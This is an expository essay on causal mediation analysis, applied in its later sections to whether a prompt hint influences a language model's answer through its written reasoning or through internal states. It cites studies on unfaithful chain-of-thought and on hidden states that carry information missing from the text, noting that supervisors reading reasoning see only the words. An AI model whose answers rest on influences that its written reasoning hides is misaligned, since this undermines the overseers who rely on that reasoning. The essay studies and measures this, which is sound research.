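Interventional effects do not always add up to the total effect. The lottery breaks any link between confidence and employment, so even the average of Y(1, G(1)) can differ from the average outcome after an ordinary workshop. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, also doubt that anyone would carry out the intervention, since doctors rarely assign treatments by such lotteries.

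Miles raises a more fundamental problem, which is that an interventional indirect effect can be large even when the treatment affects nobody's outcome through the mediator. Suppose a leaflet persuades half of a population to take vitamin pills, but the pills do nothing for them. The other half would benefit from the pills but never take them, with or without the leaflet. The leaflet therefore doesn't improve anyone's health through the pills. But it raises the share of people taking pills by 50 percentage points, and pills handed out at random would help half the people who got them. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points.

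If researchers knew beforehand which half each person belonged to, they could draw pill-taking separately within each half, and the effect would correctly be zero. This solution fails in Miles's own counterexample, because the relevant difference between people appears in a variable that the treatment affects. The false indirect effect can then be arbitrarily close to 25 points in either direction.

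VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated such an example in 2017. They argued that it would arise only in extremely unusual settings, where the people whose mediator responds to the treatment are entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Such complete separation is probably rare, but Miles proves that the interventional effect can have the wrong sign even without it. The effect can be negative when the treatment helps some people through the mediator and harms nobody through it. Drawing the mediator separately for people with different values of L does not solve the problem either.

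Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, responds to Miles's criticism with measures that are zero whenever the treatment has no effect along the path in question, even if the treatment affects a confounder. The approach is inspired by studies of hiring discrimination such as the résumé experiment, where a new name changes only the information about race that reaches the employer. Díaz similarly leaves the treatment itself alone and replaces the value that passes along a chosen arrow with a random draw. The measures describe how strongly a cause operates along a path, but they do not predict the result of anything a doctor or government could do.

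*General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) develops related effects by replacing one of L's two conflicting values with a substitute called its "recanting twin". It also includes a separate term for the confounding through L, and this term is zero when L is not a confounder of this kind. Statisticians are still studying how these effects behave, as the title of *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) suggests.

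### Splitting the treatment

Robins and Richardson took a different approach and intervened on parts of the treatment. Suppose the workshop has two components. One is training in how to look for a job, which affects depression only by helping people find work. The other is the company of fellow participants, which affects their mood but not their chances of employment. We call the first component X_M and the second X_Y. In the actual trial, everybody got both or neither, but we can imagine a workshop that offers only company:

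Separable direct effect = E[Y(X_Y = 1, X_M = 0)] − E[Y(X_Y = 0, X_M = 0)]

Separable indirect effect = E[Y(X_Y = 1, X_M = 1)] − E[Y(X_Y = 1, X_M = 0)]

A person could attend the company-only workshop, so defining these two effects doesn't require combining incompatible treatments. The effects also add up to the total effect. Researchers can estimate them from the original trial with the mediation formula if they assume that each component works only in the way described, and that they have measured every common cause of employment and depression. A future trial with four groups, one for each combination of components, could measure the effects directly and test these assumptions.

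If the workshop also affects confidence, researchers have to decide which component is responsible. In the earlier example, this changes the share of people who would avoid depression:

| Quantity | What determines employment and confidence | Share who avoid depression |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Each person has the job status they would have after the booklet, and the confidence they would have after the workshop | 0 to 40 percent |
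| Interventional | Job status comes from a lottery, and confidence from the workshop | 24 percent |
| Separable, if training builds confidence | The company-only workshop leaves confidence as it would be after the booklet | 40 percent |
| Separable, if company builds confidence | The company-only workshop raises confidence as much as the full one | 60 percent |

The percentages differ because these are different questions, so a researcher cannot use one as a convenient estimate of another.

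Separable effects are only as credible as the account of how the treatment divides into components. Nabi and Benkeser think the approach may be reasonable for some vaccines, where one ingredient produces immunity and another produces side effects. It is harder to justify for most treatments. For example, Breum and colleagues suppose that eating peanuts has one component that works through antibodies and another that does not, but it is hard to imagine a food that contains only one of them.

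Separable effects do not help with unmeasured confounding either. Breum and colleagues find that if the mediator and the outcome may have unmeasured common causes, the bounds for separable and natural direct effects are identical. They therefore advise researchers to choose between the two based on which question interests them and which answer they can explain.

### Natural effects as single-world mixtures

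In September 2026, Nabi and Benkeser proposed a way to keep the natural effects. They argue that we could rewrite Y(1, M(0)) without combining two treatments if a characteristic people have before treatment determined their untreated mediator value.

In one of their examples, the treatment is a COVID-19 vaccine, the mediator is infection, and the outcome is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that can follow either infection or, rarely, vaccination. Let S = 1 for people whose exposure and susceptibility would lead to infection if they were unvaccinated, and S = 0 for everyone else. The authors assume that people with S = 0 never become infected, vaccinated or not, while people with S = 1 always do if unvaccinated. Then S equals M(0), and:

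E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[Y(1, 1) | S = 1] · P(S = 1) + E[Y(1, 0) | S = 0] · P(S = 0)

This is a mixture of two groups, each with one treatment and one mediator value. The natural direct effect becomes an average of two controlled direct effects: the vaccine's effect on myocarditis with infection present, among people who would otherwise catch the virus, and its effect without infection, among people who would never catch it. The second is a useful measure of safety on its own, because it is the vaccine's effect on people who gain no protection from it.

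The assumptions are strong, implying, for example, that the vaccine never causes anyone to become infected. To calculate the effects without observing S, researchers must also assume that S makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same treatment, infection status and recorded characteristics. Among uninfected vaccinated people, those the vaccine protected must therefore have the same risk of myocarditis as those who would have escaped infection anyway. Since S equals M(0), this is very close to assuming cross-world independence again. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings.

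Their approach is more useful if researchers can observe S, because they can then test several of the conditions. In the aspirin example, researchers could ask patients about their usual aspirin use before randomising both the drug and the aspirin. This would let them tell the two populations apart, because habitual aspirin users on the drug would recover only with aspirin in population A and only without it in population B.

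## What is the mediator when a language model reasons?

With aspirin, everyone agrees that the mediator is the amount a patient takes. But a language model's "reasoning" could mean three things. The first is the string, the exact sequence of tokens the model generates before its answer. The second is the content, which is what those tokens express, such as a calculation or an argument for option B. The third is the internal states, the numbers the model computes while it generates the text. How much of a hint's influence passes "through the reasoning" depends on which of these we choose.

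### The string and its content

Researchers often diagram a language model's reasoning as prompt → reasoning → answer. This diagram is ambiguous because its nodes could stand for strings or for information.

If the prompt, reasoning and answer are treated as strings, their order determines most of the causal graph. A model generates each token from the tokens before it, so the prompt can affect the reasoning, and the reasoning can affect the answer, but the answer can't affect the reasoning that came before it. The only open question is whether the prompt also affects the answer directly. An experimenter can test this by changing the prompt, keeping the reasoning string fixed, and checking whether the answer changes.

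If the points in the diagram stand for information, the order of the text is much weaker evidence of causal order. A model might effectively decide on option B while it processes the prompt, and then write an argument for B. The written answer would still come last, even though the decision came first and shaped the reasoning. Two experiments can therefore seem to test the same diagram when the points stand for text in one and information in the other.

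*Thought Branches* shows how much the choice of mediator matters. Macar and colleagues transplanted only reasoning that did not mention the hint, and the transplanted text made the model choose the hinted answer more often. If the mediator is the whole string, some of the hint's influence therefore passed through it. If the mediator is whether the text mentions the hint, none of the influence did, because its value is "no" both in these runs and in runs without a hint.

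Content also depends on who is reading. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) distinguishes the effect of the property a writer intends from the effect of the property readers perceive, and equates the two only by assuming that readers perceive the intention correctly. When a model reasons, it is both the writer and the reader whose reading affects the answer, while the researcher who labels the content is a different reader.

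*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how far the two readings could diverge. One imagined program computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, by working out each number from the earlier ones. A second program writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead. At each step it subtracts 10 from the numbers it has written, computes the next Catalan number, and adds 10 before writing it down. Both programs work equally well, but someone who took the second program's numbers at face value would misunderstand them. The paper therefore uses "reasoning tokens" for the sequence that the model uses, and "reasoning text" only for what that sequence means to an English reader.

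Treating content as the mediator also makes consistency harder to satisfy. Every string with the same content would have to affect the answer the same way, even if one sounds confident and another hesitant. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) notes that text often combines several such features, a form of confounding that makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

### What a model can use when it answers

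The string may seem to avoid these difficulties, because we can copy it exactly. But a model doesn't work on the string alone. Most language models are transformers, which process text as follows:

1. For each token, the model computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, at each of its layers. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, has 36 layers.
2. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from the states of earlier tokens. The states at a prompt token therefore depend only on the prompt, but the states at a reasoning token depend on the prompt as well as on the reasoning so far.
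3. The software stores the parts of these states that later tokens will need, in what engineers call the key-value cache.
4. When the model generates the answer, it draws on the stored states at the prompt tokens and on those at the reasoning tokens.

A hint can affect the answer in three ways. The model can use the stored states at the hint's tokens when it answers. The hint can change which words the model writes in its reasoning. It can also change the states at the reasoning tokens even when the words stay the same, because the model computes those states from the hint as well as the words.

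Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the full sequence of tokens. That sequence includes the prompt, so the reasoning text alone does not determine what the cache contains.

We can write this as a formula. Let P(x) be the states at the prompt tokens when the prompt is x, and H(x, m) the states at the reasoning tokens when the prompt is x and the text is m. Apart from the random draw of tokens, the answer is:

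Y(x, m) = g(P(x), H(x, m))

If the text is the mediator, we measure the direct effect by changing x and keeping m fixed, which changes both P and H. If the mediator is H, the states at the reasoning tokens, we keep H fixed, so only P changes. Influence that passes through H without changing the text is therefore direct when the text is the mediator and indirect when H is.

The invented hint example from earlier shows the difference. Suppose we could put the hint in the prompt but keep both the reasoning text and its states from runs without the hint, and that the model then gave the hinted answer in 19 percent of runs. The other three rates are the same as before:

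| Prompt when the model answers | Reasoning text from | Reasoning states computed | Hinted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Run without hint | Without hint in view | 14% |
| Hint | Run without hint | Without hint in view | 19% |
| Hint | Run without hint | With hint in view | 34% |
| Hint | Run with hint | With hint in view | 76% |

With the text as the mediator, the natural direct effect is still 20 points and the total indirect effect is 42. With the states as the mediator, they are 5 (19 − 14) and 57 (76 − 19). The 15 points between the second and third rows move from the direct effect to the indirect effect, although the model's behavior is the same. No ordinary prompt produces the second row, so an experimenter has to create it by combining stored states from two different runs.

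### Evidence that identical text can have different effects

Experiments on a memory-saving technique suggest that these states can matter a lot. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then removes the block, and the model continues from the summaries. But the stored states for each summary were computed while the model could still attend to the whole block.

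A comparison version discards the stored states after each summary and recomputes them from the prompt and the summaries alone. The words of each summary stay the same. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 66.1 to 50.8 percent.

Some of that drop may have occurred because the recomputed states were unfamiliar to the model, not only because they were less informative. The model had trained with summary states that reflected the removed blocks. The comparison also covers whole solutions, in which each recomputation can change the reasoning that follows. It shows that the states affect how a model continues, but it doesn't isolate their effect on the final answer.

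In a second experiment, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit code into one block and trained a small separate network to predict the digits from stored states. The words of the summary after that block had nothing to do with the code, but the network identified 65 percent of the digits from the summary's states in Qwen3-8B and 71 percent in Qwen3-32B, compared with 10 percent by guessing. From the next summary, which could not attend to the block, it identified 27 and 23 percent, respectively. From a summary that came before the code, it did no better than chance. This shows that the states carry information that is missing from the words, but not that the model uses it.

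The same distinction affects how researchers define faithfulness. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) call reasoning faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the reasoning text. They train a model to rely on its reasoning, then stop the answer tokens from attending to the question. This blocks the route through P but leaves H, which the model computed while it could attend to the question. The researchers acknowledge this and count any information about the question that H retains as passing through the reasoning. In effect, the mediator is the text in their definition of faithfulness but the states in their method of enforcing it.

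They also tried deleting the question and having the model answer from the reasoning text alone, which removes both routes. On 500 school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 94.4 percent with blocked attention and 93.8 percent with deletion, a difference of three questions. When the researchers replaced the question with another and kept the reasoning text, the answer changed in 0.2 percent of cases with blocked attention and in 20.2 percent with deletion. A deleted question should have no influence, so the test must also be measuring something else, perhaps changes in the answer options or random sampling. We therefore can't use it to determine how much influence the states carried.

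### Transplanting text and patching states

When Macar and colleagues transplanted reasoning text into a new prompt, the model computed new states for it. This removed any influence that the original states carried beyond the words. A transplant therefore treats the text as the mediator.

Activation patching leaves the tokens of a run unchanged and replaces some of the internal states with states from another run. Researchers mostly use it to find which parts of a model produce a particular behaviour.

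Patching also involves a choice between pure and total indirect effects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting states from a treated run into an untreated run measures the pure effect, while putting untreated states into a treated run measures the total effect. The paper studies how GPT-2, an early language model, picks the right name to complete a sentence about two people. One component's pure effect on the model's preference for the right name was 2.58, but its total effect was only 0.29, because the component contributes much less when the rest of the model is processing the intact prompt.

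Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, patched hidden states from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. They tested two models on 1,319 school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7 percent of them when told to answer directly and 84.6 percent when it reasoned step by step. Each patch copied the hidden state at a single reasoning token to the end of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer. For 99.5 percent of the problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer, including many where the written reasoning had gone wrong.

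The large number of attempts makes that figure less impressive. A 150-token solution, with patches at 16 layers, gives 2,400 chances to succeed. Individual patches succeeded much less often, 18 to 33 percent of the time depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced the successful states with random numbers of the same overall size, a fifth of those patches still worked.

It's also unclear whether the states contained solutions. After a patch, the model could write a response of any length, and patches from verbs and names often led it to reason step by step. Patches from verbs succeeded 42 percent of the time, compared with only 13 percent for patches from the numbers in a calculation. Patches from early in the reasoning also worked better than later ones. If the states held finished solutions, we'd expect patches from numbers and later tokens to work best. Many of the patches may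 simply have prompted the model to start reasoning.

### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, use patching to score how strongly an answer depends on the states at the reasoning tokens. They start with a text that contains a question, some reasoning and the answer, and a shorter version that leaves out the reasoning. At one layer at a time, they replace the states at the reasoning tokens with states from the shorter version. They record D_R, the resulting fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability. As a control, they patch the same number of randomly chosen tokens elsewhere and record the average fall, D_C. The CoT Mediation Index is:

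CMI = (D_R − D_C) / (D_R + D_C)

The index is set to zero if it would be negative or if both falls are negligible. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. Falls of 0.006 and 0.002 also give 0.5. The index only compares the reasoning tokens with other tokens, so despite its name, it does not measure the share of an effect that passes through a mediator.

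On yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, the index averaged across layers ranged from zero to 0.12 for 11 models. In most of them, only a few layers had any effect. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained for reasoning, scored 0.082, while phi-4, a model nearly four times its size, scored 0.0065. The researchers describe low scores as a "bypass" and conclude that models can generate fluent explanations without depending on them much. They caution that information may already have moved from the reasoning tokens to other tokens at an earlier layer, in which case a low score at a later layer doesn't mean that the model ignored the reasoning.

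A more basic problem, found in the appendices, is that most of the patched "reasoning" was not the model's own. For StrategyQA, it consisted of facts and intermediate questions from the dataset, followed by the line "Let's think step by step." For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was only that line. The index was close to zero on TruthfulQA, as expected when there is no reasoning to use.

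Only the maths problems came with full worked solutions, and for these the index varied from 0 to 0.87. But that test used DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot model. The samples were tiny, at 20 StrategyQA questions, 10 TruthfulQA questions and 20 maths problems. In the summary of results, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B have identical entries in every column, which looks like a copying error. Comparing reasoning tokens with a control is sensible, but these results are very weak evidence about whether models use the reasoning they write.

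### Is reasoning in the states rather than the text?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should treat internal states as the main object of study by default. When a model writes out its reasoning, the process usually changes the content of the text, the internal states that carry intermediate results, and the amount of computation all at once. Any of these could improve the model's answers. For example, earlier researchers found that meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of reasoning on some tasks, which suggests that the benefit came from the extra computation.

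Wang sets five tests that a set of internal states must pass to count as a mediator:

- The states predict the outcome before the decisive step appears in the text.
- Removing them does more harm than a comparable sham intervention.
- Inserting the right states into a failing run helps more than inserting random ones.
- The effect is clearly larger than that of the strongest sham.
- Keeping the states while corrupting the text does less harm than keeping the text while removing the states.

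Wang applied the tests to three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives average results in points. A positive number in the last column means the states mattered more than the text.

| Task | Removing the states | Inserting the right states | States compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problems, ordinary version | −9.4 | +7.0 | +5.6 |
| School maths problems | −8.6 | +6.3 | +4.9 |
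| Artificial problems that require a visible trace | −4.7 | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Questions that require a written search plan | −5.0 | +2.7 | −1.9 |

On the ordinary tasks, the states passed all five tests. Where the task forced the answer to depend on a written trace or plan, the text mattered more. Wang also compared ways of improving answers using equal amounts of computation. Methods that act on internal states did best on ordinary tasks, methods that act on the text did best where the answer had to depend on it, and using more computation did best on harder maths problems where searching through many attempts helps. Wang therefore presents the claim about states as a default rather than a universal rule.

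The intervention tests are stronger evidence than the passcode experiment, because they show that the states affect performance. The comparison between states and text is harder to interpret, because damage to a text and damage to a list of numbers have no common unit. The last column therefore partly reflects how severely Wang corrupted each. The design of the last two tasks also nearly guarantees the text's advantage on them.

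The text and the model's internal states are successive links in one chain, because text can affect an answer only through the states that the model computes from it. Evidence that the states matter therefore doesn't count against the text. The states also depend on the text, because information moves only upwards through the layers within one step, and the result at the top can return to the bottom only as a token that the model has written. Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory is wiped every ten seconds and you can add only one word each time. You may do a lot of thinking that never reaches the board, but a long solution still has to pass through it.

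The choice of mediator therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning needs to know what passes through the text, because they can't read anything else. The string is also the easiest of the three to set exactly, which makes it the natural choice for experiments. But with the string as the mediator, the direct effect includes everything that the prompt contributes through the states at the reasoning tokens. The direct effect can therefore be large even when the model relies heavily on its reasoning, if the prompt changes how the model processes the same words.

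## Which assumptions hold by design when the model can be rerun?

To measure natural effects directly, researchers would have to test the same people both with and without the treatment, which Pearl calls "rarely feasible". They can run the same language model under both conditions as often as they like. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) describes today's models as stateless, meaning that they keep no memory of what they have generated. The crossover design's assumption that the first round does not affect the second therefore holds, unless someone puts text from the first run into the second prompt.

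### The assumptions one at a time

Take one question and two versions of the prompt, with the hint (x = 1) and without it (x = 0). The mediator is the full reasoning text, token for token. We can then write the model in the form of Pearl's equations:

M(x) = f_M(x, ε_M)

Y(x, m) = f_Y(x, m, ε_Y)

For patients, the errors ε stood for everything else that affects them. For a language model, they are only the random numbers the software uses to draw tokens, with ε_M for the reasoning and ε_Y for the answer.

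**Treatment ignorability** holds because the experimenter sets the prompt, and the random numbers used in sampling don't depend on it. We don't need random assignment to make two groups comparable, since each question receives both prompts.

**Mediator ignorability** was the hard assumption to justify for people, because two students could be equally concerned about public order and still differ in ideology. A language model computes its internal states from the prompt and the text so far. If two runs start from the same prompt and produce the same reasoning text, these states are the same when the answer begins, and so is the probability of each answer. Only the draw of the answer can differ, so the reasoning and the answer have no unmeasured common cause.

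The question affects both the reasoning and the answer. But it is part of the prompt, so we can do the calculation separately for each question and average the results, as researchers do with recorded characteristics.

**Confounders that the treatment affects** can also occur in a model. For example, it might effectively settle on option B while processing the hint, and this could shape both the reasoning and the answer. In people, such a variable is an obstacle because the relation between its value with the treatment, L(1), and its value without it, L(0), is unknown. In a model, the prompt fully determines the states at its tokens, so L(1) is the same in every run with the hint and L(0) is the same in every run without it. Both values are fixed, which removes the obstacle, and the early decision counts as one of the ways the prompt affects the reasoning and the answer.

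Cross-world independence follows, as in Pearl's model, if the noise terms ε_M and ε_Y are independent. An engineer can check this by reading the code to see whether the software draws new random numbers for the answer, whereas no experiment can check it for patients.

**Consistency** holds in the formal sense because the model runs the same computation on the same tokens, whoever wrote them. Copied reasoning has to match the original exactly, including how the software splits it into tokens. If the model reacts oddly to reasoning it would not have written after that prompt, the reaction is part of Y(x, m), though it may make the result harder to interpret.

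An experimenter can satisfy **positivity** by placing any text after any prompt. Positivity would be a serious problem if we could only observe ordinary runs. Suppose a text is 300 tokens long, and each token is 10 percent less likely under one prompt than under another. The whole text is then about 50 trillion times less likely, so we would never see it under both prompts. Some texts may have a probability of exactly zero, because sampling software often excludes the least likely tokens, as it did in the experiments of Macar and colleagues.

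### The derivation

The argument can be set out in the same way as Pearl's proof from 2001. It is a deduction from how the software works, and no experiment has to confirm it if its premises are true. For one question, with prompt x at the answer and reasoning written under prompt x′:

E[Y(x, M(x′))]

1. = Σₘ E[Y(x, m) | M(x′) = m] · P(M(x′) = m). We sort the runs by the text that the model would write under x′. Consistency lets us replace M(x′) by m.
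2. = Σₘ E[f_Y(x, m, ε_Y) | f_M(x′, ε_M) = m] · P(M(x′) = m). This only writes out the two equations.
3. = Σₘ E[f_Y(x, m, ε_Y)] · P(M(x′) = m). The random numbers behind the text carry no information about those behind the answer, so we can drop the condition.
4. = Σₘ E[Y | prompt x, text m] · P(text m | prompt x′). Both factors describe things that the experimenter can make the software do.

Line 3 requires cross-world independence when the subjects are people. The last line is the mediation formula, but we now get its first factor by placing text m after prompt x instead of waiting for the two to occur together.

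Nobody could list every possible text m, so the experimenter samples texts under x′, places each after x, and averages the answers that follow.

The independence in line 3 applies within one question. Across questions, the model may write more favourable reasoning without the hint where such reasoning has more effect. Averaging the texts and the answers separately over all questions would then miss this covariance, which is the same error that arose from using the formula in populations A and B.

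### Reusing the random numbers of one run in another

The derivation concerns averages. We might also ask whether, in a single run where the model gave the hinted answer, it would have given that answer without the hint. To answer, we need to define "the same run" when the prompt is different. A natural proposal is to keep the random numbers the same.

Chatzi and colleagues do this with a method called Gumbel-max sampling, as do Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. For each token t in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number U_t from a particular distribution, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability p_t and picks the token with the highest total:

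chosen token = argmaxₜ (log pₜ + Uₜ)

This method picks each token with probability exactly p_t. It also separates the model's probabilities, p, from the randomness in sampling, U, so we can change either one while holding the other fixed.

Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5. The software adds each token's random number to the natural log of its probability and picks the token with the higher total. The totals are −0.31 and −0.42, so it picks A. If a different prompt changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the same random numbers give −0.16 and −0.70, and the software picks A again. If the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.7, the totals are −1.00 and 0.14, and it picks B. In general, when the random numbers stay the same, the choice can only switch to a token whose probability has grown relative to that of the original choice,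 a property called counterfactual stability.

In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model's output gives blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. The researchers replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue. With the original random numbers, the output continues that purple is the colour of lavender, whereas new numbers might produce a thank-you to the user for asking. The researchers store the random number generator's state at every token, because the new run begins partway through the answer and restarting the generator from its original seed would give the tokens the wrong numbers. If nobody has stored the states, Ravfogel and colleagues show how to sample random numbers from among those that would have produced the observed text.

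The way we link the random numbers in two runs is called a coupling. To see what depends on it, take the invented hint example and suppose that the question has only two options. We give the model reasoning that it wrote without the hint, and let it answer with and without the hint in the prompt. The hinted answer appears in 34 and 14 percent of runs. This table shows how often adding the hint changes the answer under three couplings:

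| Random numbers for the two answers | Changed to the hinted answer | Changed away from it | Net change (NDE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same, with Gumbel-max | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| Drawn separately | 27% | 7% | 20 points |
| Opposed, so that a high number in one run means a low one in the other | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

The natural direct effect is the same in every row. It is an average difference, which equals the difference between two averages. Each average comes from runs with a single combination of prompt and text, so how we pair the runs doesn't change it. The same is true of both indirect effects, provided that no coupling links the random numbers used for the reasoning to those used for the answer.

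Claims about individual runs do change with the sampling method. Of the 34 runs that gave the hinted answer with the hint in view, 20, 27 or 30 (59, 79 or 88 percent) would have given a different answer without it. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that two sampling methods can agree in every possible experiment and still imply different counterfactuals. We could look up which method a particular piece of software uses, but an engineer could replace it without changing any probability. It would be strange if that replacement changed whether the hint was responsible for an answer.

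Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, found a similar problem when comparing models. In one of their examples, three models answer two questions and are ranked by how often each model's answer beats another's. The third model comes top and the first comes last when the models use separate random numbers, but the first comes top when they share random numbers, even though each model is just as likely to give a good answer as before.

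In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object to shared token noise for another reason. In their example, a model playing an adventure game chooses option 2, hiding from a bear. In a second scene, option 2 is confronting a lion. Reusing the noise makes the model more likely to choose "2" again, when a sensible counterfactual would make it more likely to be cautious again. The same problem would arise in a multiple-choice test if the two prompts listed the options in different orders. Their method works with the meaning of an action. They prove that averaging its counterfactuals over the noise gives the ordinary effect of the intervention, so here too the disagreement is only about single runs.

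### Filling the four cells

The derivation leads to a simple experiment. For each question:

1. Write two prompts that are identical except for the hint.
2. Generate the same number of reasoning texts under each prompt, say 100, and keep all of them.
3. Place every text after both prompts, mark the reasoning as finished, and have the model answer, using new random numbers.
4. Calculate the share of hinted answers in each of the four cells.

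With the numbers from the hint example, the cells are:

| | Texts written without the hint | Texts written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without the hint in the prompt | A = 14% | C = 26% |
| Answer with the hint in the prompt | B = 34% | D = 76% |

The effects are then differences between cells. The NDE is B − A and the total NIE is D − B, while the pure NIE is C − A and the total NDE is D − C. The mediated interaction is D − B − C + A.

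Cells A and D put each text back after its own prompt, so their rates should match those in uninterrupted runs. If they don't, something in the procedure, such as the way it marks the end of the reasoning, has changed the model's behaviour. This is worth checking before interpreting B and C.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong, because a model may continue to reason after the transplanted text. In cell B, it could write another paragraph about the hint before answering. The mediator would then no longer be the text we had chosen, and influence that passed through the new paragraph would count as direct. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, show that this extra reasoning can matter a great deal. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined between reasoning and direct answers, nothing stopped the model from reasoning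 before its "direct" answer. They then forced direct answers by writing the beginning of the answer themselves and stopping the model after a few words. For the most accurate of their 36 models, reasoning added 2.7 points over requested direct answers and 16.0 points over forced ones.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues measured cells A and D, and a version of C that used one hand-picked text per question. They cut this text off after each sentence in turn and let the model continue from there, which is a good way to see how the hint's influence builds up. They did not measure cell B, which is needed to calculate either the natural direct effect or the total indirect effect.

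### How precise are the results?

If a cell contains n independent answers and a share p are hinted answers, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 answers and a share near 50 percent, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The difference between two such cells has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so its 95 percent confidence interval extends about 14 points either way. The mediated interaction combines four cells, which raises the standard error to 10 points. Reducing the standard error of a simple difference to 2 points would require 1,250 answers per cell.

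One hundred runs per prompt are therefore rather few for judging a single question. If a hint had no effect on a question where the rate was 50 percent, the question would still pass Macar and colleagues' 10-point test about 7 percent of the time. Averages over many questions are much more precise. An error of 7 points on each of 40 questions becomes about 1.1 points on their average, although that average describes only those 40 questions.

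We can also get more out of the same number of texts. In the hint example, the standard error of the natural direct effect with 100 texts per cell depends on the method:

| Method | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Different texts in cells A and B | 5.9 |
| The same texts in both cells | 5.5 |
| The same texts, and the same random numbers for the answer | 4.0 |
| The same texts, with answer probabilities read directly | 2.0 |

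Sharing random numbers helps because the same random variation affects both cells and partly cancels out. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that sharing them reduces the variance of the difference between two scores by twice their covariance. When they compared two small Llama models on computer science questions, shared random numbers gave the same precision with 40 percent fewer samples. The reduction reached 75 percent for nearly identical models and disappeared for very different ones. They compared models, but the same algebra applies to two prompts.

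When the answer is a single token such as "B", reading its probability from the model works even better than drawing the answer 100 times, because it removes the randomness of sampling the answer. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which we have to adjust for the temperature the model uses in practice. For longer answers, we usually have to sample.

The indirect effect benefits less because it compares two different sets of texts, and the variation between texts remains even when we know each text's answer probability exactly. In the example, reading probabilities cuts the standard error of the total indirect effect from 6.4 points to 4.0. Reusing random numbers for the reasoning is unlikely to help much either. Ravfogel and colleagues observe that small differences in token choice accumulate quickly, so two long texts may soon have little in common.

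Zaman and Srivastava read answer probabilities in this way. Their direct effect is B − A and their indirect effect is the pure version, C − A, so the two don't have to add up to the total effect. Their stated set-up uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Each prompt therefore produces one text, and they average over questions instead of runs.

Greedy decoding gives a valid answer to a narrower question, namely how the hint affects a model that always picks the most likely token. That can differ considerably from its effect in normal use. In the hint example, 80 percent of texts written without the hint do not favour the hinted option, while 80 percent of those written with it do. If the greedy text is of the more common kind each time, the results are:

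| Effect, in points | One greedy text per prompt | Average over sampled texts |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 80 | 62 |
| NDE | 10 | 20 |
| Pure NIE | 20 | 12 |
| Total NIE | 70 | 42 |

The greedy method misses the 20 percent of unhinted texts that favour the option anyway, and the hint has its largest direct effect after those texts. Adding more questions would not correct this. Drawing 100 answers from a single text has the same weakness, since it gives a precise result for only that text. With a limited budget, it is better to sample many texts and read one set of answer probabilities for each.

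### What the experimenter has to be sure of

The derivation depends on four conditions, any of which can fail in practice:

- **The experimenter knows the whole context.** The function f_Y must receive nothing except the prompt, the text and new random numbers. A company that runs a model may add its own instructions, or notes from earlier conversations, which could differ between runs and affect both the reasoning and the answer.
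- **There is no hidden reasoning.** If the user sees only a summary, the summary is not the full mediator, and two runs with the same summary may have reached it by different routes. This is a practical obstacle with the strongest commercial models. Ariel and colleagues note that flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off.
- **Nobody selects among the samples.** P(text m | prompt x′) has to describe all the texts that the model writes under x′. Software that generates several attempts and shows the best one changes this distribution, as does a researcher who keeps only the texts that led to a particular answer.
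- **The answer uses independent random numbers.** It is easy to break this condition by accident, because a transplant takes two separate calls to the model and programmers often fix the seed of each call so that others can reproduce the result.

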